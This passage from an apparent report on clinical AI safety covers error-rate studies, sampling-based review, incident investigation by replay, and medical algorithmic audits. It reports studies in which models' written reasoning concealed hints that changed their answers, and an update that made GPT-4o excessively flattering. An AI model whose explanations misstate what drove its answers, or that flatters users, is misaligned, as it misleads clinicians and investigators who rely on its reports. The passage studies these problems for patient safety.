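Vendors have also disputed the scores. Lazarus reports that the July 2026 results included GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, and that Doximity Ask, an assistant for doctors, came first. Daniel Nadler, who runs the rival OpenEvidence, objected to re-tests, arguing that software retains the questions. Wu and colleagues had kept some cases private and asked the vendors of clinical tools for connections that wouldn't store them. They also trained two models on the public cases, and both then scored almost perfectly on those cases but not on the private ones. No tested system showed that gap, which is good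 evidence that none had memorised the public cases. The check wouldn't detect a vendor that had stored the private cases during an earlier test.

A more alarming figure comes from *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, April 2026), a study from Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston. The study tested 21 models on 29 published teaching cases, revealed step by step. According to Mass General Brigham's *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, the models got the final diagnosis right more than 90% of the time but failed to produce an appropriate differential diagnosis more than 80% of the time.

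Each question had a list of options, and a model "failed" if it left out any correct option or included any incorrect one. If a question lists eight diseases and a model judges each correctly 80% of the time, it will get the whole question right only 17% of the time (0.8⁸), a failure rate of 83%. The study's accuracy scores, which evidently gave partial credit, were about 21 percentage points lower for differentials than for final diagnoses. That is a real weakness, but a much smaller one than the headline figures suggest.

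The study's overall score, PrIME-LLM, is also easy to misread. Rao and colleagues plotted each model's accuracy on five kinds of task on a radar chart and measured the area inside the line. Scores ranged from 0.64 for Gemini 1.5 Flash to 0.78 for Grok 4. But area grows with the square of accuracy, so a model that was 88% accurate on every kind of task would score 0.77 (0.88²).

Rao and colleagues did their analysis in 2025 and left reasoning modes off where they could, so users of the same models may have got better answers. On the other hand, the cases were publicly available and may have been in some models' training data.

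The way a test scores empty answers can change how models rank. In *IatroBench* (2026), a test of six models from April, GPT-5.2 had an average omission score of 1.13 and Claude Opus 4.6 had 0.79, with higher scores being worse. Eighteen of GPT-5.2's 125 scores were for empty outputs, each marked as a 4. Without them, its average would be about 0.65, better than Claude's. An empty answer doesn't help a patient, but a user will notice it at once, whereas an omission in a fluent answer is easy to overlook.

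Tests of chatbots for patients have produced both high and low error rates. *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test* (Jia, Omar and colleagues, 2026) cites a benchmark in which ChatGPT Health recommended care that wasn't urgent enough in 51.6% of true emergencies. That rate covers only emergencies, so if one user in 50 had an emergency, the error would occur in about 1% of all conversations. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) cites an evaluation in which physicians judged 5% to 13% of chatbots' answers to real patients' questions unsafe. Neither study followed patients to see what happened to them.

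### Errors in real use

Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, added an LLM to its electronic records in early 2024. Clinicians could click a button to get comments on their notes so far, including other possible diagnoses and gaps in the examination. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) covers a random sample of 1,469 consultations from 16 clinics between July and September 2024, when the model was GPT-4o. Kenyan doctors compared the clinician's first notes, the AI's comments and the final record.

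Hallucinations occurred in 50 consultations (3.4%) and potentially harmful recommendations in 115 (7.8%). Some hallucinations were misread abbreviations. For example, a clinician wrote "FGC" for "fair general condition", and the model expanded it to "female genital circumcision". Most of the potentially harmful recommendations were for unsuitable medicines or left out an important possible diagnosis.

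Both rates are based only on consultations in which the clinician asked for the AI's fullest review. Clinicians used the tool in 47% of all consultations, perhaps more often for difficult patients, so the rates don't apply to the clinics' patients in general.

Most records had only one reviewer, so the 7.8% estimate is less certain than its confidence interval (6.5% to 9.3%) suggests. By the formula for imperfect reviewers, a false alarm rate of 5% would account for more than half of it. The reviewers rated 37 of the 115 recommendations as major concerns, and one reviewer reported 10 of them. Each reviewer read at most about 120 records, so this person saw no more than 8% of the records but reported 27% of the major concerns. The researchers re-examined the major concerns and found that many were judgement calls. Most were omissions, such as failing to object to a wrong treatment that the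 clinician had already entered.

The same reviewers had safety concerns about the clinicians' own first notes in 547 consultations (37%). The comparison is unfair to the clinicians, who hadn't finished when they clicked the button, but it suggests that an AI error rate means little without the error rate of the care patients would otherwise get.

*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, 2026) reports a pilot of AI scribes at the University of California, Davis, in July and August 2024. The 31 participating doctors used a scribe for 7,545 notes and rated 356 of the drafts from their own clinics. They reported omissions in 18% of these drafts, hallucinations in 11.5%, and wrongly included or misattributed information in 9.3%. In 19 drafts (5.3%), they found an error that could have caused serious harm if left uncorrected.

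The survey took doctors a median of 38 seconds per note, which suits a busy clinic, but it probably missed many errors. The doctors reported 142 errors, or 0.4 per note, whereas Biro and colleagues found about three per note when they compared scribes' drafts with scripts. The two studies used different products and definitions, and the Davis form recorded each type of error only once per note. But the Davis doctors also worked from memory, typically about four hours after the visit, which makes omissions easy to miss. The sample wasn't random either, since the doctors had volunteered for the pilot and most rated fewer than the 20 notes requested.

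User feedback covers far more notes but reveals a much smaller share of the errors. In *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied comments that doctors at a large US hospital system sent from within a scribe app between June 2024 and October 2025. Of 50,123 patient encounters, 467 (0.93%) had a written comment. The comments came from 55 of the 470 doctors, and one doctor wrote 151 of them. Among the safety-related comments, the largest group (18.5%) concerned medicines, such as wrong doses. Another large group concerned sleep medicine, apparently because one sleep specialist commented a lot.

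At Davis, doctors had some concern about 32% of the drafts they rated. If the same share held for these 50,123 encounters, about 16,000 drafts would have raised concern, and the comments would cover only about 3% of them. Dai and colleagues warn against treating a lack of comments as a sign of safety, because a doctor may correct an error without reporting it. Comments like these can reveal kinds of error that nobody expected, but they can't show how often errors occur.

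### Errors that reached a patient

Of the 115 potentially harmful recommendations in Kenya, 67 appeared fully or partly in the final record, or 4.6% of the consultations. The clinics' quality team checked follow-up records and incident reports and found no patients harmed as a result. But clinics often don't hear about patients who get worse and go elsewhere.

The scribe studies don't go this far. Taylor also reports that doctors left 14.9% of 960 drafts completely unedited, but this isn't enough to calculate how many notes went into the record with a potentially serious error. Multiplying it by the 5.3% of drafts that had such an error gives about 0.8%, which assumes that doctors were equally likely to edit good and bad drafts and always fixed the serious error when they edited. Doctors probably edited bad drafts more often, which would make the true rate lower, and probably missed some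 serious errors when they edited, which would make it higher.

| Study | What the rate counts | Out of | Date of use or testing | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Cases with a potentially severe error | 100 test cases and their variants | May–June 2026 | 2.9–24.6% |
| Rao and colleagues | Differential diagnoses that weren't perfect | Questions in 29 teaching cases | 2025 | Often over 80% |
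| Agweyu and colleagues | Potentially harmful AI advice | 1,469 consultations using the AI | July–September 2024 | 7.8% |
| Agweyu and colleagues | Harmful advice in the final record | The same 1,469 consultations | July–September 2024 | 4.6% |
| Taylor | Drafts with a potentially serious error | 356 drafts rated by their own doctors | July–August 2024 | 5.3% |
| Dai and colleagues | Encounters with a written comment | 50,123 encounters using the scribe | June 2024–October 2025 | 0.93% |

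None of these rates measures whether patients did better or worse because of the AI. That requires comparing patients treated with and without it, as in the cluster-randomized trial *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*.

### Old difficulties and a new one

Chart review has several of the same problems. There is often no agreed right answer, so researchers rely on expert opinion, and experts differ. NOHARM counted three physicians' ratings of an action as concordant if the highest and lowest were no more than two points apart, and 95.5% of the sets of ratings met this test. But ratings of 7, 8 and 9 would also meet it, even though they mean that omitting the action could cause mild, moderate and severe harm respectively. The Davis survey defined an omission as anything the doctor "would have included" in the note, so the standard depended on the doctor.

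Outcomes are often unknown too. Every harm in NOHARM is a physician's judgment of what could happen, since no patient received the advice.

AI makes diagnostic errors much harder to count, because its advice can change the care that would have revealed them. Suppose that 1,000 patients come to a hospital with dizziness and 20 of them are having a stroke. An AI tool recommends a scan for 100 patients, including 12 of the 20. The doctors follow its advice, so the other eight stroke patients go home without a scan. Three of them return and get the right diagnosis, while the other five recover by themselves or go to another hospital. The hospital's records now show that the tool caught 12 of 15 strokes, or 80%, when it actually caught 12 of 20, or 60%.

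Good advice can also look like an error. For example, if a warning about a patient's condition leads to early treatment that prevents deterioration, the warning looks like a false alarm.

Doctors' own judgments have the same effect, because a doctor who sees no need for a scan won't find the stroke. But doctors differ, so some similar patients get a scan anyway. A tool that all of a hospital's doctors use makes their decisions more alike, which leaves fewer such patients to learn from. One solution is to run the tool for a while and record its advice without showing it to anyone, so that the doctors' decisions about whom to scan are at least independent of the tool.

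AI errors are easier to study than doctors' errors in one respect, because a hospital can store exactly what went into the tool and what came out, while no comparable record exists of what a doctor was thinking. For an AI scribe, this means keeping the recording, or at least a transcript, until a reviewer has had a chance to check the note.

### Combining reports with a random sample

A hospital can estimate the error rate of its own AI tool by reviewing the outputs that users flag and a random sample of the rest. Suppose the tool produces 10,000 outputs in a month. Users flag 200 of them, and reviewers confirm that 120 are wrong. The reviewers then check a random 490 of the other 9,800 and find 10 errors.

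- Error rate in the random sample: 10 / 490 = 2.04%
- Estimated errors among all the unflagged outputs: 2.04% × 9,800 = 200
- Total: 120 + 200 = 320 errors in 10,000 outputs, or 3.2%

Reports alone would have suggested an error rate of 1.2%. The calculation also shows that users reported about 38% of the errors (120 of about 320). If the number of reports doubled the following month, the hospital could repeat the sample to find out whether the tool was making more errors or users were reporting a larger share of them.

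The estimate of 3.2% is rough because each error in the random sample counts as 20 errors in the full set. Allowing for chance, the true rate could be from about 2% to 5%.

The hospital could instead have ignored the reports and reviewed 690 outputs chosen at random from the whole 10,000. That would take the same amount of work and estimate the error rate almost as precisely, but it would find only about 22 errors, compared with 130. Users' reports are valuable mainly because they give the hospital more examples of errors, which it needs to learn what is going wrong.

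The method works only if the sample is random. The Davis doctors chose which of their notes to rate within the days set aside for it, and a doctor in a hurry may skip the long, complicated ones. Reviewers also need to check each output against its source and apply the same standard to both groups, preferably without knowing which outputs users had flagged, since they may look harder for faults in those.

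A hospital can extend the method by sampling more heavily where errors would do the most harm, such as in emergency department notes. It then has to weight each group by its size, as Dalal and colleagues did in Boston, so that the riskiest department doesn't count too heavily in the overall rate.

### When reviewers find no severe errors

Severe errors are rare enough that a sample may not contain any, even if the tool sometimes makes them. By the rule of three, if reviewers check n randomly chosen outputs and find no severe errors, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence.

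The rule comes from calculating how high the rate could be before a sample with no severe errors became very unlikely. If the true rate is p, the chance that n outputs contain no severe error is (1 − p)ⁿ. With 300 outputs and a rate of 1%, that is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Finding no severe errors in 300 outputs is therefore just about compatible with a 1% rate, which would mean 100 severe errors a month for a tool with 10,000 monthly outputs. To rule out a rate above 0.1%, reviewers would need 3,000 outputs without a severe error.

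This calculation assumes reviewers recognise every severe error they see. If they recognise only 70%, the limit for 300 outputs rises from 1% to about 1.4%. It also assumes the outputs are independent. Three hundred notes from three doctors are weaker evidence than 300 notes from 100 doctors, because a scribe's error rate can vary with the doctor's accent.

The Kenyan study found no harm among the 67 patients whose final records contained potentially harmful advice. Even with perfect follow-up, by the rule of three, the true rate of harm among such patients could be as high as about 4%. Similarly, a model that made no severe errors on 100 different test cases could still make them in as many as 3% of similar cases, and testing it on ten rewordings of each case would not lower that limit to 0.3%.

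### Can an LLM review the records?

Reviewing 690 outputs a month takes a lot of clinicians' time, so it would help if an LLM could do the work. *Performance evaluation of ChatGPT in detecting diagnostic errors and their contributing factors* (2024) tested GPT-4 on human errors, using 545 published cases that all contained a diagnostic error. Given each case and its final diagnosis, GPT-4 detected an error in 519 (95%), but a program that always answered "error" would have scored 100%. GPT-4 also listed a median of five DEER factors per case, compared with one for physicians, which may mean it was more thorough or just less selective.

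Trujillo, Wang and colleagues (2026) included cases without errors in *A medically grounded LLM agent–based tool to detect patient safety events*. They used 300 ambulance records of children in cardiac arrest and wanted to know whether the crew had given adrenaline too late or in the wrong dose. Two physicians had reviewed each record and resolved any disagreements through discussion.

When an LLM read the whole record and gave a verdict, it found 90% of the overdoses and 98% of the delays, but 28% of its overdose verdicts and 34% of its delay verdicts were false alarms. In some cases, it counted a single dose twice because the record mentioned the dose in two places.

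In the researchers' own system, SAFE-AI, an LLM only extracts facts from the record, such as the child's weight and the time of each dose, and ordinary code then applies the rules. The recommended dose is 0.01 mg per kilogram, so a child who weighs 20 kg should get 0.2 mg, and the code would classify 2 mg as a severe overdose. False alarms for overdoses fell to 15%, but the system also found fewer of the actual overdoses than before (79%). Results for delays changed little.

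The researchers found that the most common cause of the apparent failures was disagreement between the physicians, which affected 28 of the 300 records. In another 22, the software had failed to extract a fact. Some of the apparent mistakes may therefore have been correct answers that didn't match a doubtful label. The physicians disagreed, for example, about crews who rushed a child to hospital instead of giving the drug at the scene, especially when the time was close to the ten-minute limit. Physicians would probably disagree more about missed diagnoses, which have no numerical limit.

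The study's figures need confirming. The abstract gives SAFE-AI's accuracy as 97.9% for overdoses and 91.6% for delays, but the detailed results give 85% and 94%.

LLMs seem to be better reviewers when people have already decided what counts as an error. In NOHARM, physicians have already rated a list of actions, and the LLM that marks answers only has to check which of those actions each answer contains. It agrees with physicians (kappa = 0.804) about as well as they agree with each other (0.784). LLMs do much worse when they have to choose the scores themselves. *No-Harm-Jury* cites a study in which each model was consistent with itself, but different models' scores hardly agreed. Krippendorff's alpha, which like kappa is 0 at chance level, was about 0.042.

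*No-Harm-Jury* deals with this by combining the scores of several models, which helps if their mistakes are unrelated but can't correct a mistake they all make. An LLM reviewer may well share the blind spots of the LLM it checks, since the two may have learned from similar text or even be the same model. In *IatroBench*, a Claude Opus model was the judge, and Claude Opus 4.6 got the best omission score. Its answers may have been the best, but a reader can't rule out that the judge overlooked the same things the model left out.

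The standard that reviewers use can also have blind spots. Eight LLMs suggested the actions in NOHARM, and physicians then condensed and rated them. If all eight omitted something important, it may not be on the list, and a model wouldn't lose marks for leaving it out. Wu and colleagues did guard against favouritism in the marking, and OpenAI's models still scored highest when Claude or Gemini was the marker. They also found that models from different companies corrected each other's answers better than models from one company did, which suggests that different companies' models share only some of their blind spots.

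In the dizziness case, a reviewing LLM from another company would still miss the error if it had only the scribe's note and the software's ranking, because the two are fully consistent with each other.

A hospital can still use an LLM reviewer if it checks a random sample of the notes the LLM clears. Suppose the LLM flags 1,000 of 10,000 notes and clears the rest. If clinicians check 400 of the cleared notes against the recordings and find eight errors, there are probably about 180 errors among all the cleared notes (8 / 400 × 9,000). The hospital can add these to the errors that clinicians confirm in the flagged notes, as it would with user reports.

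## How can an investigation establish what part the AI played?

An AI tool can make an error that changes nothing, or one that leads a doctor to the wrong diagnosis. To tell which happened, investigators have to discover that an AI was involved, save the evidence before it disappears, reconstruct what the clinician saw and did, and test whether a better output would have changed the result. They can then ask why the hospital was using the tool in that way. Much of this is ordinary root cause analysis, with its known weaknesses. Testing the effect of a better output is new, because investigators can rerun software on the same case a hundred times, which they can't do with a doctor.

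### Recognising that an AI was involved

A signed note usually reads as if the doctor wrote it, so an AI scribe's error can look like the doctor's. The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* describes a patient in England who was told they had demyelination, the nerve damage behind multiple sclerosis. The test result was "null demyelination", but an AI scribe had left out "null". Healthwatch England, the country's patient watchdog, says patients are often the ones who notice such errors.

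England's Health Services Safety Investigations Body opened an investigation into AI scribes in hospitals in August 2026, partly because routes for recognising and reporting AI-related incidents are "not yet mature enough" (quoted in HTN, *Investigation launches into use of ambient voice technology in hospitals*, 2026). *From model failure to system harm* notes that even reports that mention a device that uses AI often give too little detail to separate the AI's contribution from everything else.

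Investigators can reduce the problem by asking in every case which software contributed to the record or the decision. They should also ask about chatbots on doctors' own phones, which leave no trace in the hospital's systems. In the dizziness case, they need to identify the AI scribe as well as the decision-support software.

### Saving the evidence

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists the information that developers and users of AI should keep. The paper is about agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, but most of the list also applies to clinical tools. The list includes the full input, the output, any written reasoning, the exact model version, a log of recent changes, and settings such as the temperature, which controls how much chance affects the choice of words.

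For the dizziness case, the evidence would be spread across several organisations:

| Evidence | Who probably holds it | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Recording and transcript of the visit | Scribe vendor or hospital | Whether the word "suddenly" was lost in transcription or in the summary |
| Draft note, signed note and edits | Hospital | What the doctor changed |
| Decision support's input and output | Vendor or hospital | What information the ranking used |
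| Model version, instructions and settings | Vendor and the model's developer | Whether a replay uses the same system |
| Times at which screens opened and closed | Hospital | Whether the ranking appeared before the doctor chose a diagnosis |

Some of this evidence is soon deleted. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, the AI developer Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and both Anthropic and OpenAI offered some customers agreements under which they kept nothing. Thirty days would be long enough to investigate a missed stroke that doctors recognise after six days, but not a missed cancer found a year later. A hospital with a no-storage agreement would need to keep its own copies.

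Keeping full records puts patients' privacy at risk, because the recordings and inputs contain confidential information. Removing names helps, but *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) cites research in which attackers recovered sensitive information from similarly anonymized data. A reasonable compromise is to keep full records for a limited time and extend that time when somebody reports a problem.

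### What the clinician saw and did

The hospital's logs may show when the doctor opened the scribe's draft, what they edited and when the ranking appeared. If the doctor entered inner-ear disease at 10:02 and the ranking appeared at 10:04, the doctor can't have got the diagnosis from the ranking, although the ranking may have made them more confident. Logs can't show how carefully the doctor read the draft, which may have been open for three minutes without being read.

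Investigators therefore also need to interview the doctor, preferably soon and before the doctor sees the note again. They could ask what the patient said about the dizziness before asking about the draft and the ranking. They could also ask the patient, who may remember describing a sudden start. But both the doctor and the patient already know about the stroke, which may affect what they remember.

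### Replaying the case

Suppose investigators have the scribe's note and access to the same version of the decision support software. On the day of the visit, stroke wasn't among the software's first three diagnoses. The investigators run the original note 100 times. Then they add the word "sudden", change nothing else, and run it another 100 times. The results, which are invented, are:

| | Stroke among the first three | Stroke not among the first three |
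|---|---|---|
| Original note | 31 | 69 |
| "Sudden" restored | 92 | 8 |

Restoring one word raised the rate by 61 percentage points. Allowing for chance, the real difference is probably between 50 and 72 points.

We can also use these counts to judge the one list the doctor saw. With the word restored, the software would still leave stroke out of the first three in about 8 of 100 runs. So at most 8 of the 69 failures would have happened anyway, and at least 61 (88%) depended on the missing word. The software would very probably have put stroke in the first three that day if the scribe had kept the word.

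A single rerun could have misled the investigators. Stroke had a 31% chance of appearing with the original note, and if it had appeared, they might have concluded that the omission didn't matter.

Investigators should also make a medically meaningless change, because any new wording can affect an LLM's answer. In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) tested six models on reworded medical exam questions. The rewording changed between 10% and 51% of the answers, depending on the model. If adding the patient's occupation to the note raised stroke's position as much as adding "sudden" did, they would have found an unstable tool rather than an important omission.

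Investigators need to test the scribe separately by running the recording through it many times. If it omits the sudden onset in 95 of 100 runs, the fault is systematic and will affect other patients. If it does so in 3 of 100, this patient was unlucky, though the same error will happen often in a busy hospital.

### The doctor can't be replayed

The replay shows how the omission affected the software's list, but not how the list affected the doctor. The doctor heard the patient describe the sudden onset and may have settled on inner-ear disease before looking at the screen. Investigators can't test this by repeating the visit with a different list, because the doctor would remember the case.

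The nearest substitute is to give the case to other doctors, some with stroke on the list and some without. Suppose 60% of them look for a stroke when it's among the first three diagnoses and 30% do so when it isn't. If the list is the only thing that affects them, the scribe's omission changes the share who look further as follows:

- With "sudden" in the note: 0.92 × 60% + 0.08 × 30% = 57.6%
- Without it: 0.31 × 60% + 0.69 × 30% = 39.3%

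A 61-point difference in the software's output leads to a difference of about 18 points in what doctors do. These figures describe doctors in general, and the doctor in this case may have been unusually cautious or trusting. A replay also can't show whether an earlier diagnosis would have limited the damage.

### Can a model's written reasoning serve as testimony?

Many LLMs write out their reasoning before they answer. Investigators can rely on this text to learn why the software ranked inner-ear disease first only if the reasoning is "faithful", meaning that it describes what actually determined the answer.

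One way to test whether an AI's explanation reveals what influenced its answer is to add a misleading hint and see whether the explanation mentions it. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) gave ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro 100 medical exam questions, each with a hint that a particular wrong option was correct. The models chose that option in 74% to 85% of cases. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations, and Claude mentioned it about half the time.

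*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 models that anyone can download and run, using science and general knowledge questions. When a hint changed a model's answer, its reasoning acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of cases, depending on the model. Earlier research had found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. A keyword search found acknowledgements much more often in the models' reasoning than in their final answers (about 87.5% against 28.6%). An investigator who has only the answer shown to the doctor may therefore be missing the most useful text.

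Real notes rarely contain hints about the right answer, but ordinary facts can also influence an AI's answer without appearing in its explanation. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) describes a medical question on which the patient's mental state on arrival affected a Claude model's answers more than any other factor, yet the model's explanations never mentioned it.

The opposite test removes something that the reasoning does mention. When Afolabi and colleagues blanked out the material behind one reasoning step at a time, only about 10% of the removals changed the answer. Bolla and colleagues asked models to name the clinical facts behind their answers, then deleted each fact from the question. Deleting a fact changed the answer 23.3% of the time, and only 19.2% of the time when the fact was a symptom.

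These low figures don't prove that the models ignored the other facts. If a patient has a fever, a cough, crackles in the lungs and a shadow on the X-ray, a good doctor would still diagnose pneumonia if any one of them were missing. On the other hand, models sometimes change their answers to the same question, so some of the facts that seemed to matter may not have. This could also explain why, in Bolla's study, deleting facts changed wrong answers more often than right ones (40% against 21%). A model that is close to choosing another option will change its answer more easily, whichever fact is deleted.

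In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) changed a detail in each question instead of deleting it, for example by reversing a symptom's severity or the patient's sex. In 72.9% of cases, the reasoning didn't mention the new detail and the answer stayed the same. Two clinicians who checked 197 edited questions found the original answer still defensible in 98.5% of them, so keeping it was often reasonable. But some of the reasoning was plainly about the original question. When the researchers changed "acute" mountain sickness to "chronic", a small Llama model still explained how to treat the acute kind.

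The models whose reasoning Xu and colleagues could read were all small, and most of the models in these experiments are now old. Newer models may be more faithful, but a hospital can't assume that. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) recommends testing faithfulness by changing the input instead of judging it from the text alone.

Written reasoning is still useful as a source of ideas to test. If the decision support's reasoning in the dizziness case included "gradual onset", investigators would know the software had added a detail that wasn't in the note. They could then replay the case with the onset stated correctly. Asking the model weeks later why it chose inner-ear disease is much less useful, because it would write a new explanation with no memory of the first run.

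### Doctors don't fully know their reasons either

Doctors can't always explain their decisions accurately either, so it would be unfair to compare these models with a doctor who could. In *General practitioners' tacit and stated policies*, Evans, Harries and colleagues tested family doctors' accounts in 1993 with a method similar to a replay. They showed 35 doctors 130 imaginary patients with high cholesterol and asked how likely they would be to prescribe a drug. Thirteen facts varied from patient to patient, so the researchers could calculate how much each one affected a doctor's decisions. They then asked the doctors what had influenced them.

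Of the 34 doctors interviewed, 31 said that a family history of heart disease made them more likely to prescribe, but it measurably affected the decisions of only 7 of the 33 whose results were usable. The match was closer for diabetes, which 28 of the 34 said made them more likely to prescribe and which measurably affected the decisions of 20 of the 33. Some doctors may have given family history too little weight to detect in 130 cases, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large gap.

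A later study, *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions* (2000), suggests a reason. The facts doctors called important were similar to those they had chosen to look at, but not to those that had affected their decisions. A doctor may remember reading about a patient's family and take this as evidence of having used the information.

Doctors and models both cite facts that made little difference to their answers, but they may differ in what they leave out. When doctors in Evans's study said they hadn't used a fact, they usually hadn't, whereas models often failed to mention a hint that had changed their answer. However, the researchers asked the doctors about each fact in turn, while the models wrote their explanations without being asked about specific facts. A fair comparison would give both the same list of questions.

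Investigators can check the model's account against a replay of the actual case, but they have to weigh the doctor's account against the logs, the patient's memory and what similar doctors do.

### Looking beyond the software and the doctor

By this point, investigators may know that the scribe's omission changed the ranking and that the doctor agreed with it. They still need to know why nothing stopped the error. Did anyone test the scribe on consultations about dizziness before the hospital bought it? Did anyone tell doctors during training that omissions are more common than invented facts? Did the hospital shorten appointments because the scribe was supposed to save time?

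Johnston, Adams and Kalra (2026), in *After harm involving AI*, recommend adapting the London Protocol, an established investigation method that uses one incident as a "window on the system". They were replying to Macrae's essay in the *Journal of the Royal Society of Medicine* on what will happen when AI contributes to a patient's death or injury. Macrae argues that investigators will need clinical, technical and organisational evidence together, and expects them to have trouble getting it.

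The first obstacle is that no single organisation has all the evidence. A hospital can supply the note and the staff rota, but it may have to ask a vendor for the logs, and the vendor may depend on another company for the model. Each may also share as little as possible for fear of blame or a lawsuit. But Berz (2026) argues in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* that courts may draw unfavourable conclusions when a party fails to preserve or disclose evidence it controls. Hospitals would do better to settle access to the evidence in their contracts with vendors, before anyone is hurt.

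Opaque models are harder to investigate. In April 2025, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering. Ezell and colleagues note that the cause wasn't obvious even to OpenAI, which suspected that several changes had each looked beneficial alone but caused the problem together. A hospital has far less information than the developer. Investigators can partly avoid this problem with a replay, which can show that a missing word changed the output even if no one can explain what happened inside the model.

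### The medical algorithmic audit

An incident investigation starts with one patient. To find out whether the same fault threatens others, a hospital can use the medical algorithmic audit, which Liu, Glocker and colleagues (2022), in *The medical algorithmic audit*, adapted from a general method for auditing AI. It has five stages:

1. **Scoping:** define what the tool is for and what harm it could do.
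2. **Mapping:** follow the work from the tool's input to the patient's care, and list what could go wrong.
3. **Collecting artifacts:** gather the data, the model's documentation and earlier test results.
4. **Testing:** look for patterns in the errors, compare groups of patients and try difficult inputs.
5. **Reflection:** decide whether to keep, change, restrict or withdraw the tool.

The mapping stage uses failure modes and effects analysis, a method from engineering in which a team lists possible failures before they happen. The team scores each failure for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, then combines the scores into a "risk priority number". An audit of software that detects hip fractures used scales from 1 to 4 for severity and frequency. It left out detection because staff would have struggled to notice most of the failures.

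The number is only a rough guide to what to examine first. Multiplying the scores would give 4 both to a fatal error that happened once a year (4 × 1) and to a trivial one that happened several times a day (1 × 4). Liu and Glocker's group warn against using the number to measure safety or to set a cut-off for acceptable risk.

The testing stage produces stronger evidence. In the hip fracture audit, the overall error rate was 2.5%, but the auditors noticed that many of the errors involved abnormal bones or joints. They labelled all such cases in the data and found an error rate of 50% among them. A hospital could respond by sending such scans straight to a radiologist.

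Another example is software that looks for a collapsed lung on chest X-rays. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.94 for patients with a chest drain and 0.77 for those without one. A drain is a treatment for a collapsed lung, so the software was partly recognising patients whose doctors had already made the diagnosis, and it was less accurate for the patients without a drain, who needed it most.

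For the dizziness case, auditors could collect recordings of other consultations about dizziness and count how often the scribe left out the onset. They could also compare that rate between patients with different accents, or between visits with and without an interpreter. They can do this without seeing the model's code, as long as they can run new cases and read the results. But they need both clinical and technical skills, which few people have together, and they may not think of every way the tool might fail.

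### The man who didn't have diabetes

*UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses* (Nolan, 2025) describes an incident that shows how incomplete the available explanations can be. A healthy man in his twenties in London received an invitation to a diabetic eye screening, although he didn't have diabetes. At a routine blood test the next day, a nurse questioned the diagnosis, and they looked through his records together.

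When the man obtained his full records, he traced the diagnosis to an entry labelled as produced by Annie, an AI tool from Anima Health that summarises incoming documents for doctors' practices. The entry dated from around the time he had gone to hospital with severe tonsillitis, but it made no mention of this and instead listed chest pain, probable angina and type 2 diabetes, with drugs and doses. It gave the hospital's address as "Health Hospital", 456 Care Road, "Health City".

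A National Health Service representative called it a "one-off case of human error". He said a staff member had noticed the mistakes and started to correct them, but got distracted and saved the original version. Anima didn't answer Nolan's questions.

The label on the entry showed that an AI was involved. Investigators next need to establish which document the software received. The address looks like placeholder text, so somebody may have fed the tool a sample document. The tool may instead have received the real hospital letter, or an unreadable scan of it, and invented the rest. Investigators could run the real letter through the same version of the software 100 times. If angina and diabetes appeared repeatedly, the model would be the likely source. If they never appeared, investigators should look for a different input or a fault in how the software handled documents.

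The saved versions should show whether the staff member had corrected the summary. If so, saving the wrong version was part of the cause, because the false summary would otherwise have been a near miss. But that slip would have done no harm if the AI hadn't produced a false summary in the first place. Another health service worker told Nolan that such human errors are "fairly inevitable" when an AI system produces completely inaccurate summaries.

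A single case also cannot show that the error was a one-off. The practice would need to check a random sample of its other summaries against the original documents. It could also ask how many documents the staff member had to review that day, and why the software let someone save the uncorrected text after starting to correct it.

The regulator had registered Annie as a Class I device, the low-risk category, on the understanding that a person would check each output. Even if staff were reminded to check more carefully, the same slip could happen again. A stronger change would make the software discard the old draft once editing begins, and require a matching blood test or a doctor's confirmation before adding a new diagnosis of diabetes.

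## How often do clinicians catch the AI's mistakes?

The regulator treated Annie as low-risk because a person was supposed to check its summaries, and most clinical AI tools depend on the same safeguard. Hospitals expect a clinician to read the note, message or suggestion and correct any errors. In studies that measured this, clinicians caught between about a quarter and nearly nine in ten of the errors, and the rate seems to depend heavily on the kind of error.

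### Layers of defence

Patient safety researchers usually think of such a check as one of several layers of defence. In the "Swiss cheese" model, which the British psychologist James Reason developed in the 1990s, each layer is a slice of cheese with holes in it, and an error harms a patient only when the holes in every slice line up. For a drug dose, the layers could be the doctor who prescribes it, the pharmacist who checks the prescription and the nurse who gives the drug.

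Suppose an AI tool makes an error in 4% of cases and one clinician reviews its output:

- If the reviewer misses 10% of the errors, 4% × 10% = 0.4% of cases go through with an error.
- If the reviewer misses 75% of them, 4% × 75% = 3% do.

For a tool that handles 10,000 cases a month, that is the difference between 40 and 300 errors a month. At the higher miss rate, the hospital would have as many errors as it would with no reviewer and a tool that erred in 3% of cases.

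A second reviewer should help, but multiplying the reviewers' miss rates works only if their failures are independent. Suppose half of the AI's errors are obvious and any reviewer misses 5% of them, while the other half are subtle and any reviewer misses 95%. One reviewer misses 50% of all errors. Two reviewers miss almost none of the obvious errors and 90% of the subtle ones, or about 45% overall, rather than the 25% that multiplying would give. The second reviewer mostly catches errors the first has already caught.

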